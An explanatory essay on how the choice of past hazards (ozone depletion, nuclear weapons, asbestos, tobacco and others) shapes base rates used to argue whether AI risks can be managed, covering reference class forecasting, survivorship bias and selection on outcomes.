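# Which past hazards belong in a base rate for managing dangerous technology

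## Why the choice of past cases decides the answer

A base rate is the share of past cases of some kind that ended in a given way. Doctors use base rates to tell a patient how often an operation works. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) use them too, usually without the name, to say how likely humanity is to keep a dangerous new technology under control. The usual argument is that humanity managed hard technological risks before, such as nuclear weapons and the thinning of the ozone layer, so it will probably manage AI. Opponents point to hazards that governments and companies handled badly, such as asbestos and tobacco, and conclude the opposite. Each side's conclusion depends heavily on which past cases it counts.

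### The optimistic argument from history

Bill Gates gave the plainest version of the argument from past cases in *The risks of AI are real but manageable* (July 2023). After discussing deepfakes, cyberattacks, job losses and other dangers, he said the best reason to expect that people can manage them is that "we have done it before". His main example was the car. The first crash came soon after the first cars, and people responded with speed limits, licences and drunk-driving laws instead of a ban. He also credited nuclear non-proliferation treaties and inspections, despite their faults, with preventing all-out nuclear war. Gates limited his claim to dangers already present or close, and set aside AI that could learn any subject or task. Fortune (2023) nevertheless reported him as dismissing fears that AI could destroy humanity, a much wider claim than he made.

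The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, uses a broader set of past cases. In *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), it compares AI with electricity, fossil fuel energy, motor transport, telecommunications and computing. ITIF acknowledges that these brought accidents, pollution and climate change, but judges the balance overwhelmingly positive. It expects evolving rules and practices to keep AI's risks manageable in the same way.

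Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, makes a more careful case in *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*. He treats safety as something people achieve, like wealth. For most of history, safety came after the technology. Early cars had no seat belts, and many X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation. Learning from such disasters was "a reliable path to safety", he writes, though people had to die before the safeguards arrived. Crawford rejects both complacency and defeatism, and wants the builders of AI to look for its risks and solve them, as engineers did with earlier machines.

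Crawford gives the history behind this in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, a chapter of his book *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. He begins with electrical fires. American fire insurers were losing money on them, so they sponsored a testing body, Underwriters' Laboratories, which had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance by 1923. His second example is medicines. A toxic preparation killed over 100 people in 1937, a 1938 law made American drug companies test for safety before selling, and government scientists then spent two decades working out how to do the tests properly. His third example is smog. By the early 1980s, engine changes and the catalytic converter had cut two of the main pollutants in car exhaust by 96 per cent.

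Crawford also sees a trend toward earlier safety work. People once waited for burns and poisonings before they acted. By 1975 biologists were agreeing on safety rules for genetic engineering while it was still a laboratory technique, and AI companies now test models for dangerous abilities before release. He concludes that society is "far more proactive about safety now than in the past". He gives no probability that AI will go well, and he accepts that critics who see too little safety work and critics who see too much could both be right.

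This is a fair argument that technical work can turn a hazard into a safe product, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens. Crawford chose his stories to honour technical work that had succeeded, so he had no reason to include hazards on which such work failed or never began.

### Seven cases, two answers

A hazard, in what follows, is a technology, substance or practice able to cause large harm; its risk is how likely that harm is and how bad. Seven past hazards do most of the work in arguments about AI:

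- Ozone depletion: chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the part of the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light, and in the 1987 Montreal Protocol governments agreed to phase them out.
- Nuclear weapons: the United States dropped two on Japan in 1945, and no state has used one in war since, though nine now own them.
- Recombinant DNA: joining genetic material from different organisms raised fears of new pathogens, and biologists paused some experiments until a 1975 conference at Asilomar, in California, had worked out safety rules.
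- Leaded fuel: from the 1920s refiners added lead, a known poison, to petrol so that engines would run smoothly, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021.
- Asbestos: builders used this mineral fibre for insulation and fireproofing, and it causes cancers that appear decades after people breathe it in.
- Tobacco: cigarettes, which researchers tied firmly to lung cancer around 1950, still kill millions of people every year.
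- Climate change: the burning of coal, oil and gas is warming the planet, and governments have signed treaties to limit the warming without yet stopping it.

A list of only the first three hazards gives a success rate of 100 per cent, because the ozone layer is recovering, there has been no nuclear war since 1945, and recombinant DNA has caused no epidemic. Adding the other four and counting each as a failure lowers the rate to three in seven, or 43 per cent. A list of only leaded fuel, asbestos and tobacco gives zero. The facts about each hazard are the same in every list, so the rates differ only because of which hazards are included.

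The verdicts are also rough. Nuclear weapons count as a success only to date, and the outcome of climate change is still open. Leaded fuel is a failure if judged by the decades of poisoning and a success if judged by the result. *Huge planetary problems were fixed in the past*, a review of the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon's *Solvable* (2024), names lead pollution together with the ozone hole. Counting leaded fuel as a success makes the rate four in seven. Cars, Gates's favourite example, are similarly ambiguous. He counts them as managed, and Crawford reports that deaths per vehicle were some twenty times higher in 1913 than they are now, yet road crashes still kill more than a million people a year worldwide. The burning of fossil fuels appears on ITIF's list as a technology whose benefits far outweighed its costs, but on the list of seven it is the hazard behind climate change.

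A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to a new case to base a forecast on their outcomes. An inclusion criterion is a rule, stated in advance, for deciding which past hazards belong in that class. Most arguments from history use a reference class but have no stated inclusion criterion.

### Forecasting from a reference class

Forecasters have formalized this way of reasoning, and it has a good record in at least one field, the planning of large projects. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid the foundations in 1979. They had found that people who plan something focus on its details, which the two psychologists called the inside view, and expect it to go better than such plans usually do. They recommended an outside view, which means ignoring the details at first and asking how similar efforts turned out.

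Kahneman illustrates this with a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert to recall comparable teams at the same stage. He said about 40 per cent of them had never finished, and none of the others had taken less than seven years. He also thought his own team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. Schools rarely used the curriculum.

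Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells the story and turns the idea into a procedure that planners can follow. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, calls it reference class forecasting and gives it three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the comparison to hold.
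2. Establish how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new project in the distribution, to find its most likely outcome.

In the curriculum story, the reference class was the set of comparable teams. Of those teams, 40 per cent gave up and the rest took seven to ten years. A team slightly below average belonged in the worse half of these outcomes.

The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), a study of why such projects run over budget, shows how the third step works in practice. It reports that a funder of a road who would accept an even chance of a cost overrun had to add 15 per cent to the estimate, while one who would accept only a one-in-five chance had to add 32 per cent. For a railway, a funder who would accept an even chance had to add 40 per cent.

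When an outcome has only two possible values, such as whether people managed a hazard or failed to, the distribution in the second step is a single number, the base rate.

The curriculum story also shows how that number can go wrong. Someone who had studied only finished curricula would have learned that they take seven to ten years, but not that 40 per cent of teams gave up, because those teams left no curriculum to study. This is survivorship bias, which arises when failures drop out of the record and people count only successes. In the extreme case for dangerous technology, a hazard that ended civilisation would leave nobody to add it to a list. Milder distortions matter more in practice, and a handful of famous examples is unlikely to be the "unbiased, representative population" of past cases that *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* recommends.

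Flyvbjerg had recorded costs for hundreds of roads, bridges and railways. Seven hazards with disputed outcomes are much weaker evidence. He concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all historical precedent, and that the right class of past cases is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Both limits apply to AI, and people disagree about whether the method works there at all.

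### The reference class problem

The harder difficulty lies in the first step, choosing a class of past events. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, described it in his work on probability in the first half of the twentieth century, long before anyone used the method on railways. To give a single event a probability, one must put it into a class of events and look up the frequency there, but every event belongs to many classes, and their frequencies differ. In Flyvbjerg's averages, for example, rail projects cost 44.7 per cent more than forecast, while bridges and tunnels cost 33.8 per cent more. A planner with a railway tunnel to build could use either figure. Both are correct, and the averages don't show which one to use.

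In *Multitudinous outside views*, the forecaster David Manheim gives a less tidy example. He asks in 2020 how long Kim Jong Un, the ruler of North Korea, then 37, is likely to live. Life expectancy for North Korean men is 68, but Kim's father reached 70 and his grandfather 82. A better reference class might be dictators, or dictators of small countries, or dictators of small nuclear powers who know that rebels killed Libya's ruler Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear programme. That last class fits Kim best, but he is its only member.

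Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Flyvbjerg's rule is similar: the class should be broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for comparison. The example shows why neither rule narrows the choice much. Each added detail makes the remaining cases more comparable but leaves fewer of them, and the point at which the statistics stop being reliable is a matter of judgement. With only seven hazards to start from, they are arguably unreliable already.

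In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues that the reference class problem affects versions of all the main theories of probability, not only the one that defines probability as a frequency. Treating a probability as a degree of belief, as in "I am 80 per cent confident that humanity will manage AI", therefore does not by itself avoid the problem. The versions of these theories that do avoid it, he argues, leave unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions.

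Hájek thinks part of the problem dissolves if every probability is a probability *given* some description. Two figures for the same event then need not conflict, because one can be the chance of success given that AI is a technology of the same kind as cars, and the other the chance given that it is of the same kind as tobacco. He concedes that this leaves open the practical question of which figure to act on. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* finds that statistical methods can shrink the problem for someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once, as a lender or a hospital does. It also concludes that these methods cannot solve the problem for a single case, and the arrival of AI is a single case.

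People compare AI with very different things. Manheim guesses that the economist Robin Hanson would compare it with other technologies that people called game-changing before much money went into them, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, would compare it with the evolution of intelligence. Manheim's *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* compares it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Both eventually made people better off, but he thinks they harmed most of those who lived through them, the agricultural revolution for something like ten thousand years and the industrial revolution for about a century.

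To widen the sample, Manheim asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations, then asked whether each could have left most of the people it first affected worse off. He admits that the second question was leading. ChatGPT had listed only benefits when the question was worded neutrally. He also doubts that so few cases, which differ in so many ways, can count for much against a forecaster's other beliefs about AI.

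Gates's change of mind shows most clearly how much the choice of past cases rests on judgement. His *Guest essay*, a shortened reprint of a memo from August 2026, calls analogies with past innovations "misleading". His argument is mainly about jobs. The move from farms to offices took generations and created work that needed human thought, whereas AI can quickly replace the thought itself. According to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he now sees "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the present course. Between his two essays, his view of AI changed, and with it his view of whether the car was a fair comparison, though the history of the car was the same.

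### The order of work

Manheim's remedy is to consult several reference classes at once. That helps, but someone still has to choose the classes and decide how much weight to give each. Forecasters can make these choices by rules that others can check, and set those rules before seeing how they affect the rate.

Because the choice of cases affects the answer, the order of the work matters. The first step is to define what counts as one case and what counts as success. Leaded fuel is a success if success means "under control today" but a failure if it means "under control before mass harm". The next step is to list all the hazards under consideration before applying any inclusion criterion. Whoever compiles the list has to ignore how the hazards ended, because choosing cases by their endings fixes the success rate in advance. False alarms are then removed, since we learn little about how well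 people manage real dangers from one that later evidence showed to be absent or trivial. After that come thresholds for severity, novelty, speed and how few companies or states made the technology. Only then is it worth computing the rate and seeing how it changes as the seven cases are added and removed. The last step is to check whether the criteria favoured one side, and to ask how much a rate drawn from so few cases can prove about AI.

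## Fixing the question, the unit of counting and the test of success

"Will people manage this technology?" is too vague a question to answer from a list of past hazards. It could mean three things, and each needs its own reference class. The question may be whether people will ever bring the technology under control, whether they will do so before it kills on a large scale, or whether the world will avoid a global catastrophe, meaning harm bad enough to cripple societies everywhere.

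Estimating how often hazards are controlled at all requires cases old enough for the outcome to be known. Leaded fuel is useful here because its record covers about a century, while there has been little time for control of a hazard that appeared ten years ago to fail. Estimating how often hazards are controlled in time requires ones that could have caused mass harm, since weaker hazards would not have done so even if nobody had acted. The question about global catastrophe has the narrowest class. Tobacco has killed far more people than nuclear weapons have, but it could never have brought down civilisation, so it is no evidence of how often people avert such an outcome.

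*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) shows how much an answer can depend on the wording of the question. Morone and Woodhouse asked why risky civilian technologies had produced no catastrophes in the United States, despite some close calls. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, threats to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They had expected to find that regulators had done badly, but found sensible practices, such as testing in advance and limiting the damage a mistake could do.

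Morone and Woodhouse excluded most of the bad outcomes by limiting their question to civilian technology in the United States. That left out weapons, although they thought the potential for catastrophe was almost surely greater there. It also left out the 1984 leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand people. Cigarettes were not among their five technologies, though they name smoking as the main reason for a rapid rise in lung cancer. They state most of these limits openly, and their conclusion is fair for the question they asked, but it would be a mistake to use their finding of "no catastrophes" as a base rate for dangerous technology in general.

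### What counts as one case

Whoever compiles the base rate next chooses whether to count technologies, hazards, warnings or treaties. The same history gives a different number of cases for each unit.

Ozone depletion, for example, is one hazard that prompted two warnings. In 1970 several scientists suggested that supersonic airliners might thin the ozone layer, and in 1974 two others reported that the gases in spray cans might do the same. Governments phased out the gases by treaty, whereas airlines never bought supersonic aircraft in large numbers, mostly because the planes cost too much to run. Counting warnings would therefore add a second success, one that owed much to the price of fuel. It would also give extra weight to whatever alarmed people most often. Counting treaties is more clearly flawed, because it leaves out every hazard on which governments never agreed.

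Technologies look like a more natural unit until one comes to nuclear technology, which can be one case or four:

- **Use in war.** The danger that a state will use the weapons again persists.
- **Proliferation.** Whether nine nuclear-armed states is a good result depends on how many one expected.
- **Test fallout.** Atmospheric tests between 1945 and 1980 spread radioactive material around the world, and everyone alive has received some of the radiation.
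- **Reactor accidents.** The worst, at Chernobyl in 1986, will by most estimates kill between a few thousand and some tens of thousands of people in the long run. At Three Mile Island, the worst American accident, people living within fifty miles received on average less than 1 per cent of a normal year's background radiation.

Dividing nuclear technology into more cases can change the base rate without any new evidence about it. As one case in a list of seven, it has a seventh of the weight, about 14 per cent. Splitting it into four lengthens the list to ten and raises its share to 40 per cent. The earlier tally of three successes in seven, or 43 per cent, becomes six in ten if all four nuclear cases count as successes, and four in ten if only war and reactors do.

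There is no official answer to how finely to divide nuclear hazards. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), a study from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), has two entries for them, one for nuclear agents and nuclear winter and one for radiation agents.

The best unit for a base rate is the hazard, and one technology can supply several. Two dangers count as separate hazards if each has its own route to mass harm and people could control one while failing to control the other. Nuclear war, fallout from weapons tests and reactor accidents are separate hazards by this rule. Governments stopped atmospheric testing while keeping their missiles, and a country can run safe reactors without having weapons. Proliferation is harder to classify, but it is probably better to treat it as part of the danger of war, because the spread of weapons kills nobody until someone uses one.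 Nuclear technology therefore supplies three hazards, and the item called "nuclear weapons" in the usual list of seven refers to use in war.

Splitting nuclear technology into separate hazards produces cases that are not independent. The same few governments decided whether to fight, whether to test and whether to help their allies build bombs. Three outcomes that depend so heavily on Washington and Moscow are weaker evidence than three outcomes from unrelated industries. A compiler who worries about this can give each nuclear hazard a weight of one third, so that the technology counts once in total and the base rate still reflects its mixed record.

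### Eventual control and timely control

Success can mean either eventual or timely control. A hazard passes the test of eventual control if it is under effective control today, however late that control came. The stricter test, timely control, requires that people controlled the hazard before it caused mass harm, defined as about a million deaths or irreversible global damage. Leaded fuel, for example, passes the test of eventual control but not the test of timely control.

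Using eventual control as the test favours success. A hazard that fails the test this year can still pass it in 2050, so the rate tends to rise as the cases get older. Control can also lapse. Nuclear testing looks controlled, since only North Korea has tested a weapon since the 1990s, but Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported that the United States and Russia had both threatened in late 2025 to start testing again. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that one new test could provoke others and set off an arms race.

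The threshold of a million deaths for timely control is partly arbitrary, as any figure would be. But single industrial disasters kill far fewer people, and tobacco kills millions every year, so few hazards lie close enough to the threshold for a dispute about the death toll to change how they are classified. The threshold is high compared with the harms Morone and Woodhouse had in mind. They used no precise measure, but they were thinking of threats that could kill thousands of people a year, and a hazard that killed 5,000 people annually would take two centuries to reach a million.

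The clause about irreversible global damage covers hazards for which counting deaths would detect failure too late. People usually manage risk by trial and error, but Morone and Woodhouse explain that this fails for some environmental hazards because the trial may cover the whole planet, leaving nowhere safe to make a mistake, and the damage may be permanent. Evidence can also be slow to arrive. Persuasive proof that the insecticide DDT did harm took about 25 years, and proof about lead and asbestos took longer. If a hazard can do permanent global damage before it kills many people, the absence of deaths doesn't show that it is under control.

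Moving the line changes some verdicts and leaves others alone. The nuclear hazards show this well, because their tolls are so different.

| Hazard and approximate deaths | Line at 100,000 | Line at 1 million | Line at 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accidents: thousands to tens of thousands | pass | pass | pass |
| Use in war: 110,000 to 210,000, all in 1945 | fail | pass so far | pass so far |
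| Test fallout, deaths to date: hundreds of thousands | fail | pass | pass |
| Test fallout, deaths expected over time: at least 4 million | fail | fail | pass |

The fallout figures come from a report by Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that campaigns against nuclear weapons. Its announcement of the report, *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities*, puts the deaths so far in the hundreds of thousands. The organisation expects atmospheric tests to cause at least two million extra cancer deaths in the long run, and about as many deaths from heart attacks and strokes. *'They poisoned us'* (2026), an AFP article, gives the total as at least four million. These totals depend on multiplying a very small added risk by billions of people, so they could be much too high or much too low.

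Even so, the line alone does not settle whether the two rows for fallout should count only deaths that have already happened or also deaths that can no longer be prevented. Timely control means acting while action can still help, and no treaty can recall radioactive material once it is in the air and in people's bones. It therefore makes more sense to count all the deaths a hazard has made unavoidable. By that rule, test fallout fails if the long-run estimates are anywhere near right, even though the tests that caused nearly all of it ended decades ago.

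The same reasoning applies to hazards that look safe because their harm is slow to appear. Morone and Woodhouse acknowledged that cancers from the previous twenty years of chemical use might still appear. A compiler who scored synthetic chemicals as a success in 1988 would have done so before the outcome was known.

### Cases that are still open

Some cases stay unfinished for much longer. Nobody can yet say how the danger of nuclear war will end. In the foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the astronomer Martin Rees suggested that the threat might be "merely in temporary abeyance", because the next hundred years could bring political upheavals as large as the rise and fall of the Soviet Union, and a new pair of superpowers might handle a crisis with less skill or luck than the United States and the Soviet Union had in the Cuban missile crisis. In November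 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met and repeated that nuclear war is neither feasible nor desirable, according to Cabello's report for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, *¿Hacia una nueva era nuclear?* (2026). Their need to repeat it suggests that they don't think the danger is over. Climate change is unfinished in a different way, since the harm has begun and its eventual size depends on future decisions.

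A compiler can drop such unresolved cases, count them as successes so far, or give them partial credit. In an invented list of ten hazards, suppose people controlled five, failed to control three and have yet to settle two. The success rate is 63 per cent if the open cases are dropped, 70 per cent if they count as successes, and 60 per cent if each gets half credit. The spread is modest because only two of the ten cases are open, but in a list of seven, two open cases would be more than a quarter of the evidence.

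Dropping the hazards that are still open avoids guessing how they will end, but it can leave a list of problems that were easier than average. Easy problems tend to close quickly, often as successes, while those that last for generations are likely to be hard. Dropping the open cases also excludes nuclear war and climate change, which are among the few past hazards on the scale that people worry about with AI.

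Counting open cases as successes so far has the opposite weakness, because a slow hazard counts as a success until its harm appears. In 1988 Morone and Woodhouse described the greenhouse effect as posing no actual harm for at least half a century. They left the case open and noted that it was the only one of their five on which nobody had moved beyond research to protective action. Under a "success so far" rule, it would have counted as a success that year, when action would have been cheapest.

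Giving an unresolved case partial credit requires someone to decide how much. The right amount is the chance that the case will end well, which is itself a forecast. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year. The chance of getting through the next century without one is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is about 90 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so the credit could be 0.4 or 0.9, and the compiler's opinion about nuclear war becomes part of a base rate that was meant to replace such opinions. Half credit also makes the sample look bigger than it is, because a rate of six in ten seems to rest on ten outcomes when only eight have happened.

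Given these faults, it makes sense to calculate the rate all three ways and publish the range. A conclusion that holds under only one treatment of the open cases is more about nuclear war or climate change than about dangerous technology in general.

### Counting when there are no failures

When the question is about global catastrophe, every list of past inventions gives a success rate of 100 per cent, because no invention has ever wiped out humanity. A plain count would put the risk at zero whether the list had two inventions or two thousand, although the longer record is more reassuring.

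Zach Freitas-Groff worked through this problem in 2023 in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, where he looked for starting estimates of the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things better than people can. One of his several reference classes was past inventions that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would cause human extinction. He went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked those for which he could construct a story that ended in something like extinction. Then he asked what a record of no extinctions implies about the next such invention.

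His method begins with a Jeffreys prior, a standard neutral starting assumption for an unknown rate. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Call the unknown chance that a threatening invention causes extinction *p*. The Jeffreys prior gives every value of *p* between 0 and 1 some weight, in proportion to *p*^(−½) × (1 − *p*)^(−½). Statisticians call this curve Beta(0.5, 0.5).
2. Suppose that *k* out of *n* inventions caused extinction. For any given *p*, the chance of such a record is proportional to *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*).
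3. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief on new evidence, says to multiply the two. The exponents add up, which gives *p*^(*k* − ½) × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k* − ½). This is another Beta curve, with the parameters *k* + 0.5 and *n* − *k* + 0.5.
4. The average of a Beta curve is its first parameter divided by the sum of both, so the estimate is (*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1).

The prior acts like one imaginary case, counted as half a bad outcome and half a good one, which the forecaster adds to the real cases. With no extinctions, *k* is zero and the estimate is 0.5/(*n* + 1), or 1/(2 + 2*n*). Before any evidence comes in, *n* is also zero and the estimate is one half. Each invention that passes without disaster lowers the estimate. The general formula also works for success rates, with *k* as the number of hazards that people managed.

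Freitas-Groff also wanted a pessimistic bound, which needs no prior. If each invention carries a chance *p* of extinction, the chance that all *n* of them pass safely is (1 − *p*)^*n*. He set the bound at the value of *p* that makes this chance 1 per cent, which is 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*). For ten inventions, the bound is about 37 per cent. He calls these bounds 99th percentiles, but they are not percentiles of the Beta curve, whose 99th percentile for ten cases is about 28 per cent.

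The result now depends entirely on *n*, which he estimated in three ways. First, he counted fairly distinct categories of threatening inventions, within which no invention had made an earlier one obsolete. Second, he counted each invention separately. Third, he took the share of today's emerging technologies that attract plausible claims of extinction risk and used it to estimate how many past technologies he would have found threatening. The table shows the values of *n* implied by his results.

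| What he counted | Implied *n* | Estimate, first 10 years | Bound, first 10 years | Estimate, first 50 years | Bound, first 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of threatening invention | 10 | 4.5% | 36.9% | 5.0% | 40.1% |
| Individual threatening inventions | 91 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Past inventions estimated from today's share | about 7.5 | 5.9% | 46.1% | 6.3% | 48.7% |

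Every row has zero extinctions, but the estimate depends on the unit counted. Moving from inventions to categories raises it more than eightfold, and the highest estimate is eleven times the lowest. The choice of prior matters less here, though critics of such calculations often attack it first. A flat prior, which treats every value of *p* as equally likely, gives 1/(*n* + 2) and roughly doubles each estimate.

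The chance of extinction within fifty years must be at least as high as the chance within ten, and one would expect it to be a good deal higher. In the fifty-year columns it is only slightly higher, and only because the sample is smaller. The implied number of categories falls from ten to nine and the number of inventions from 91 to 81, presumably because inventions less than fifty years old have again been dropped as unresolved.

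Freitas-Groff expects the extinction estimates to be too high, since they start from even odds and ignore, for example, the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have already survived. He gives the reference class behind them far less weight than the one built on what happened to other species when intelligent ones appeared. The choice of what to count also matters when, unlike with extinctions, there are past events to count. He made a similar calculation of the chance that an invention transforms the world as writing or the Industrial Revolution did, and got 19.5 per cent for each invention that had looked potentially transformative and 1.4 per cent for each historic invention.

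Much of the disagreement between the first two rows disappears once the forecast is in the same unit as the count. A category contains about nine inventions. If each has a 0.54 per cent chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one of the nine does so is about 4.8 per cent, close to the 4.5 per cent for a whole category. If AI is going to arrive as a long series of inventions, it would be a mistake to quote 0.54 per cent as the risk from AI as a whole.

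Another of his calculations shows how large that error can get. He used a database of AI incidents to work out what share of AI companies have had a critical one, in which many people die or nearly die, or something goes seriously wrong on a national or global scale. Since 1982, 0.034 per cent of all AI companies have had one, but the rate among major companies is 11.1 per cent, more than three hundred times as high. He also calculated a 99.3 per cent chance that at least one company in the whole field would have such an incident if history ran again. Each figure is a reasonable summary of the same few incidents, so a speaker could choose among them to make AI sound almost perfectly safe or certain to go wrong.

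Suppose people successfully managed 75 per cent of the past hazards on a list, and AI brings four hazards. The chance that people manage each one may be 75 per cent, but if the four are independent, the chance that they manage all of them is about 32 per cent.

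## Collecting candidates before looking at how they ended

Once a compiler has settled the unit of counting and the test of success, they can gather a candidate pool, which is all the hazards under consideration before any inclusion criterion applies. The main danger at this stage is selection on the outcome, or choosing cases because of how they ended.

Political scientists have studied this mistake closely, mostly in research on causes. Barbara Geddes gave a well-known example in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Other scholars had looked mainly at fast growers such as South Korea and Taiwan and concluded that repressing trade unions helped poor countries grow. Geddes checked a much larger set of developing countries and found hardly any connection, because many slow growers had repressed their unions too.

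*Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney, 1996) shows how large the distortion can be, using an imagined set of regional governments. Across the whole set, each extra point for the strength of a region's civic life goes with 0.77 extra points for its government's performance. Among only the governments that score at least 120 out of 200 for performance, the figure drops to 0.18. A region with weak civic life reaches 120 only if something else has improved its government's performance, so the remaining sample is full of governments for which civic life mattered less than usual. Choosing regions by the strength of their civic life would not have had this effect.

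Studying only well-managed hazards to learn what made them manageable can lead to the same mistake. Asbestos had a clear and credible warning in 1898, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), yet a century later many thousands of Europeans were still going to die of it. Someone who studied only ozone depletion and recombinant DNA, where scientists also gave early warnings, might credit the warnings for the good outcomes.

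### Why the first cases to come to mind make a poor sample

People who list the hazards they remember end up choosing cases by how they ended, though few intend to. Disasters are remembered because they leave victims, court cases and films. Rescues become famous if they were dramatic, as the ozone treaty was, but a danger that engineers removed before anyone got hurt leaves almost nothing to remember.

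Suppose a century produced 100 hazards and people controlled 60 of them in time. Half of the 40 failures became famous, but only one in ten of the successes did. A list drawn from memory would then have 20 failures and 6 successes, which gives a success rate of 23 per cent instead of 60. A longer list would not correct this. With 1,000 hazards in the same proportions, it would have 200 failures and 60 successes, and the rate would still be 23 per cent.

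The true odds of success are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The odds on the remembered list are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of a success's chance of becoming famous to a failure's, here 0.1 divided by 0.5. That gives 0.3, or three successes for every ten failures. The list gives the right rate only when the ratio is one, meaning successes and failures are equally easy to remember. Nobody knows the ratio for real hazards, and it probably differs from person to person. An admirer of technology may well remember successes more easily.

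### Arguing from remembered cases

Two prominent optimists about AI have argued in this way. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen traced the fear of AI back to the myth of Prometheus, who gave people fire. He wrote that fire can burn down cities but also kept people warm and safe, and that most new technologies have had far more upside than the myth suggests. In a public debate the same year, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church feared the printing press, and that people once thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour.

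Lists of technologies that frightened people include fire, writing, printing and trains, all of which turned out to be safe enough to keep. Airships frightened people too, with good reason, but they don't appear on such lists because airlines gave them up, which is another case of survivorship bias. The lists support the claim that people overestimate the dangers of technologies that later prove safe. Applying that claim to AI assumes that AI will prove safe, which is what the argument was meant to show.

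One reply is that trains and engines were not safe at first, and engineers made them safe by failing and trying again, so the lists could be evidence of how well that process works. This seems a better argument than the original one. But the disagreement then becomes whether people will get enough tries with AI, and a list of technologies where they did get enough tries cannot settle that. LeCun's list works better as an answer to someone who treats alarm itself as proof of danger, since people have plainly raised alarms about things that did little harm.

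Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about AI risk, criticized the habit in an essay on what he called the "coffeepocalypse", the argument that people once feared coffee, coffee did no harm, and so AI will do none either. He granted that there have been many moral panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games, but pointed out that people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and global warming. Anyone who dismisses a new alarm because alarms are usually false has to show that false alarms outnumber neglected dangers, and he doubted that anyone had done so.

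He also found the same fault on his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. The story shows that an eminent expert was once badly wrong, which most people already knew. Alexander's examples of tobacco and lead are open to a similar objection, since they come to mind because they did so much damage. But Alexander used them to show that the optimists' list was incomplete, which they do, and did not try to draw a rate from them.

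The best defence of using remembered cases is that most people already know of dozens of alarms and disasters, and naming one reminds them of the rest. Alexander takes this defence seriously, and concedes that most public argument would have to stop if people needed a full count before citing an example.

How much an example proves depends on how the speaker found it. If one person thinks that 80 per cent of past alarms were false and another thinks that 20 per cent were, a false alarm drawn at random is four times as likely on the first view, so it is evidence for that view. But someone who goes looking for a false alarm would find one on either view, so their example doesn't favour either. Andreessen and LeCun were looking for false alarms, and so was whoever first used coffee as an example.

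Historians have studied famous cases thoroughly, so the verdict on how they ended is more reliable than it would be for an obscure pesticide. Collier and Mahoney acknowledge that researchers pick extreme cases to look closely at the outcome that interests them. They also cite the political scientist Ronald Rogowski, who argued that some of the most influential studies in his field broke the rules of case selection and still produced valuable findings. Reading about asbestos is one of the best ways to get ideas about why companies ignore warnings. But famous cases are a poor sample for calculating a base rate, because they are often famous for how they ended.

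### Lists that other people have compiled

A ready-made list of hazards is better than memory, provided the person using it knows how the hazards were chosen. Manion and Evan, in *Twelve case studies of technological failure*, knew of no single source that lists every failure. They chose their twelve cases to fill a grid with causes of failure along one side and industrial revolutions along the other.

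Four other projects come closer to what is needed for a base rate. Edward Lawless's *Technology and Social Shock* (1977) collects public alarms. The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume gathers histories of early warnings. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that looks for historical parallels to AI, covers events that campaigners used to argue for controls. A 2022 review led by Steven Hoffman, a Canadian specialist in global health law, examines whether international treaties work.

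| Catalogue | Entry rule | Size | Built-in tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawless | News about a technology alarmed part of the public after the Second World War | 45, from more than 200 | Towards hazards that made headlines |
| European Environment Agency, 2001 | An expert could date an early warning and trace what the authorities did about it | 14 | Towards late responses |
| AI Impacts | An event increased concern and helped campaigners press for new policies | 12 | Towards hazards that got a response |
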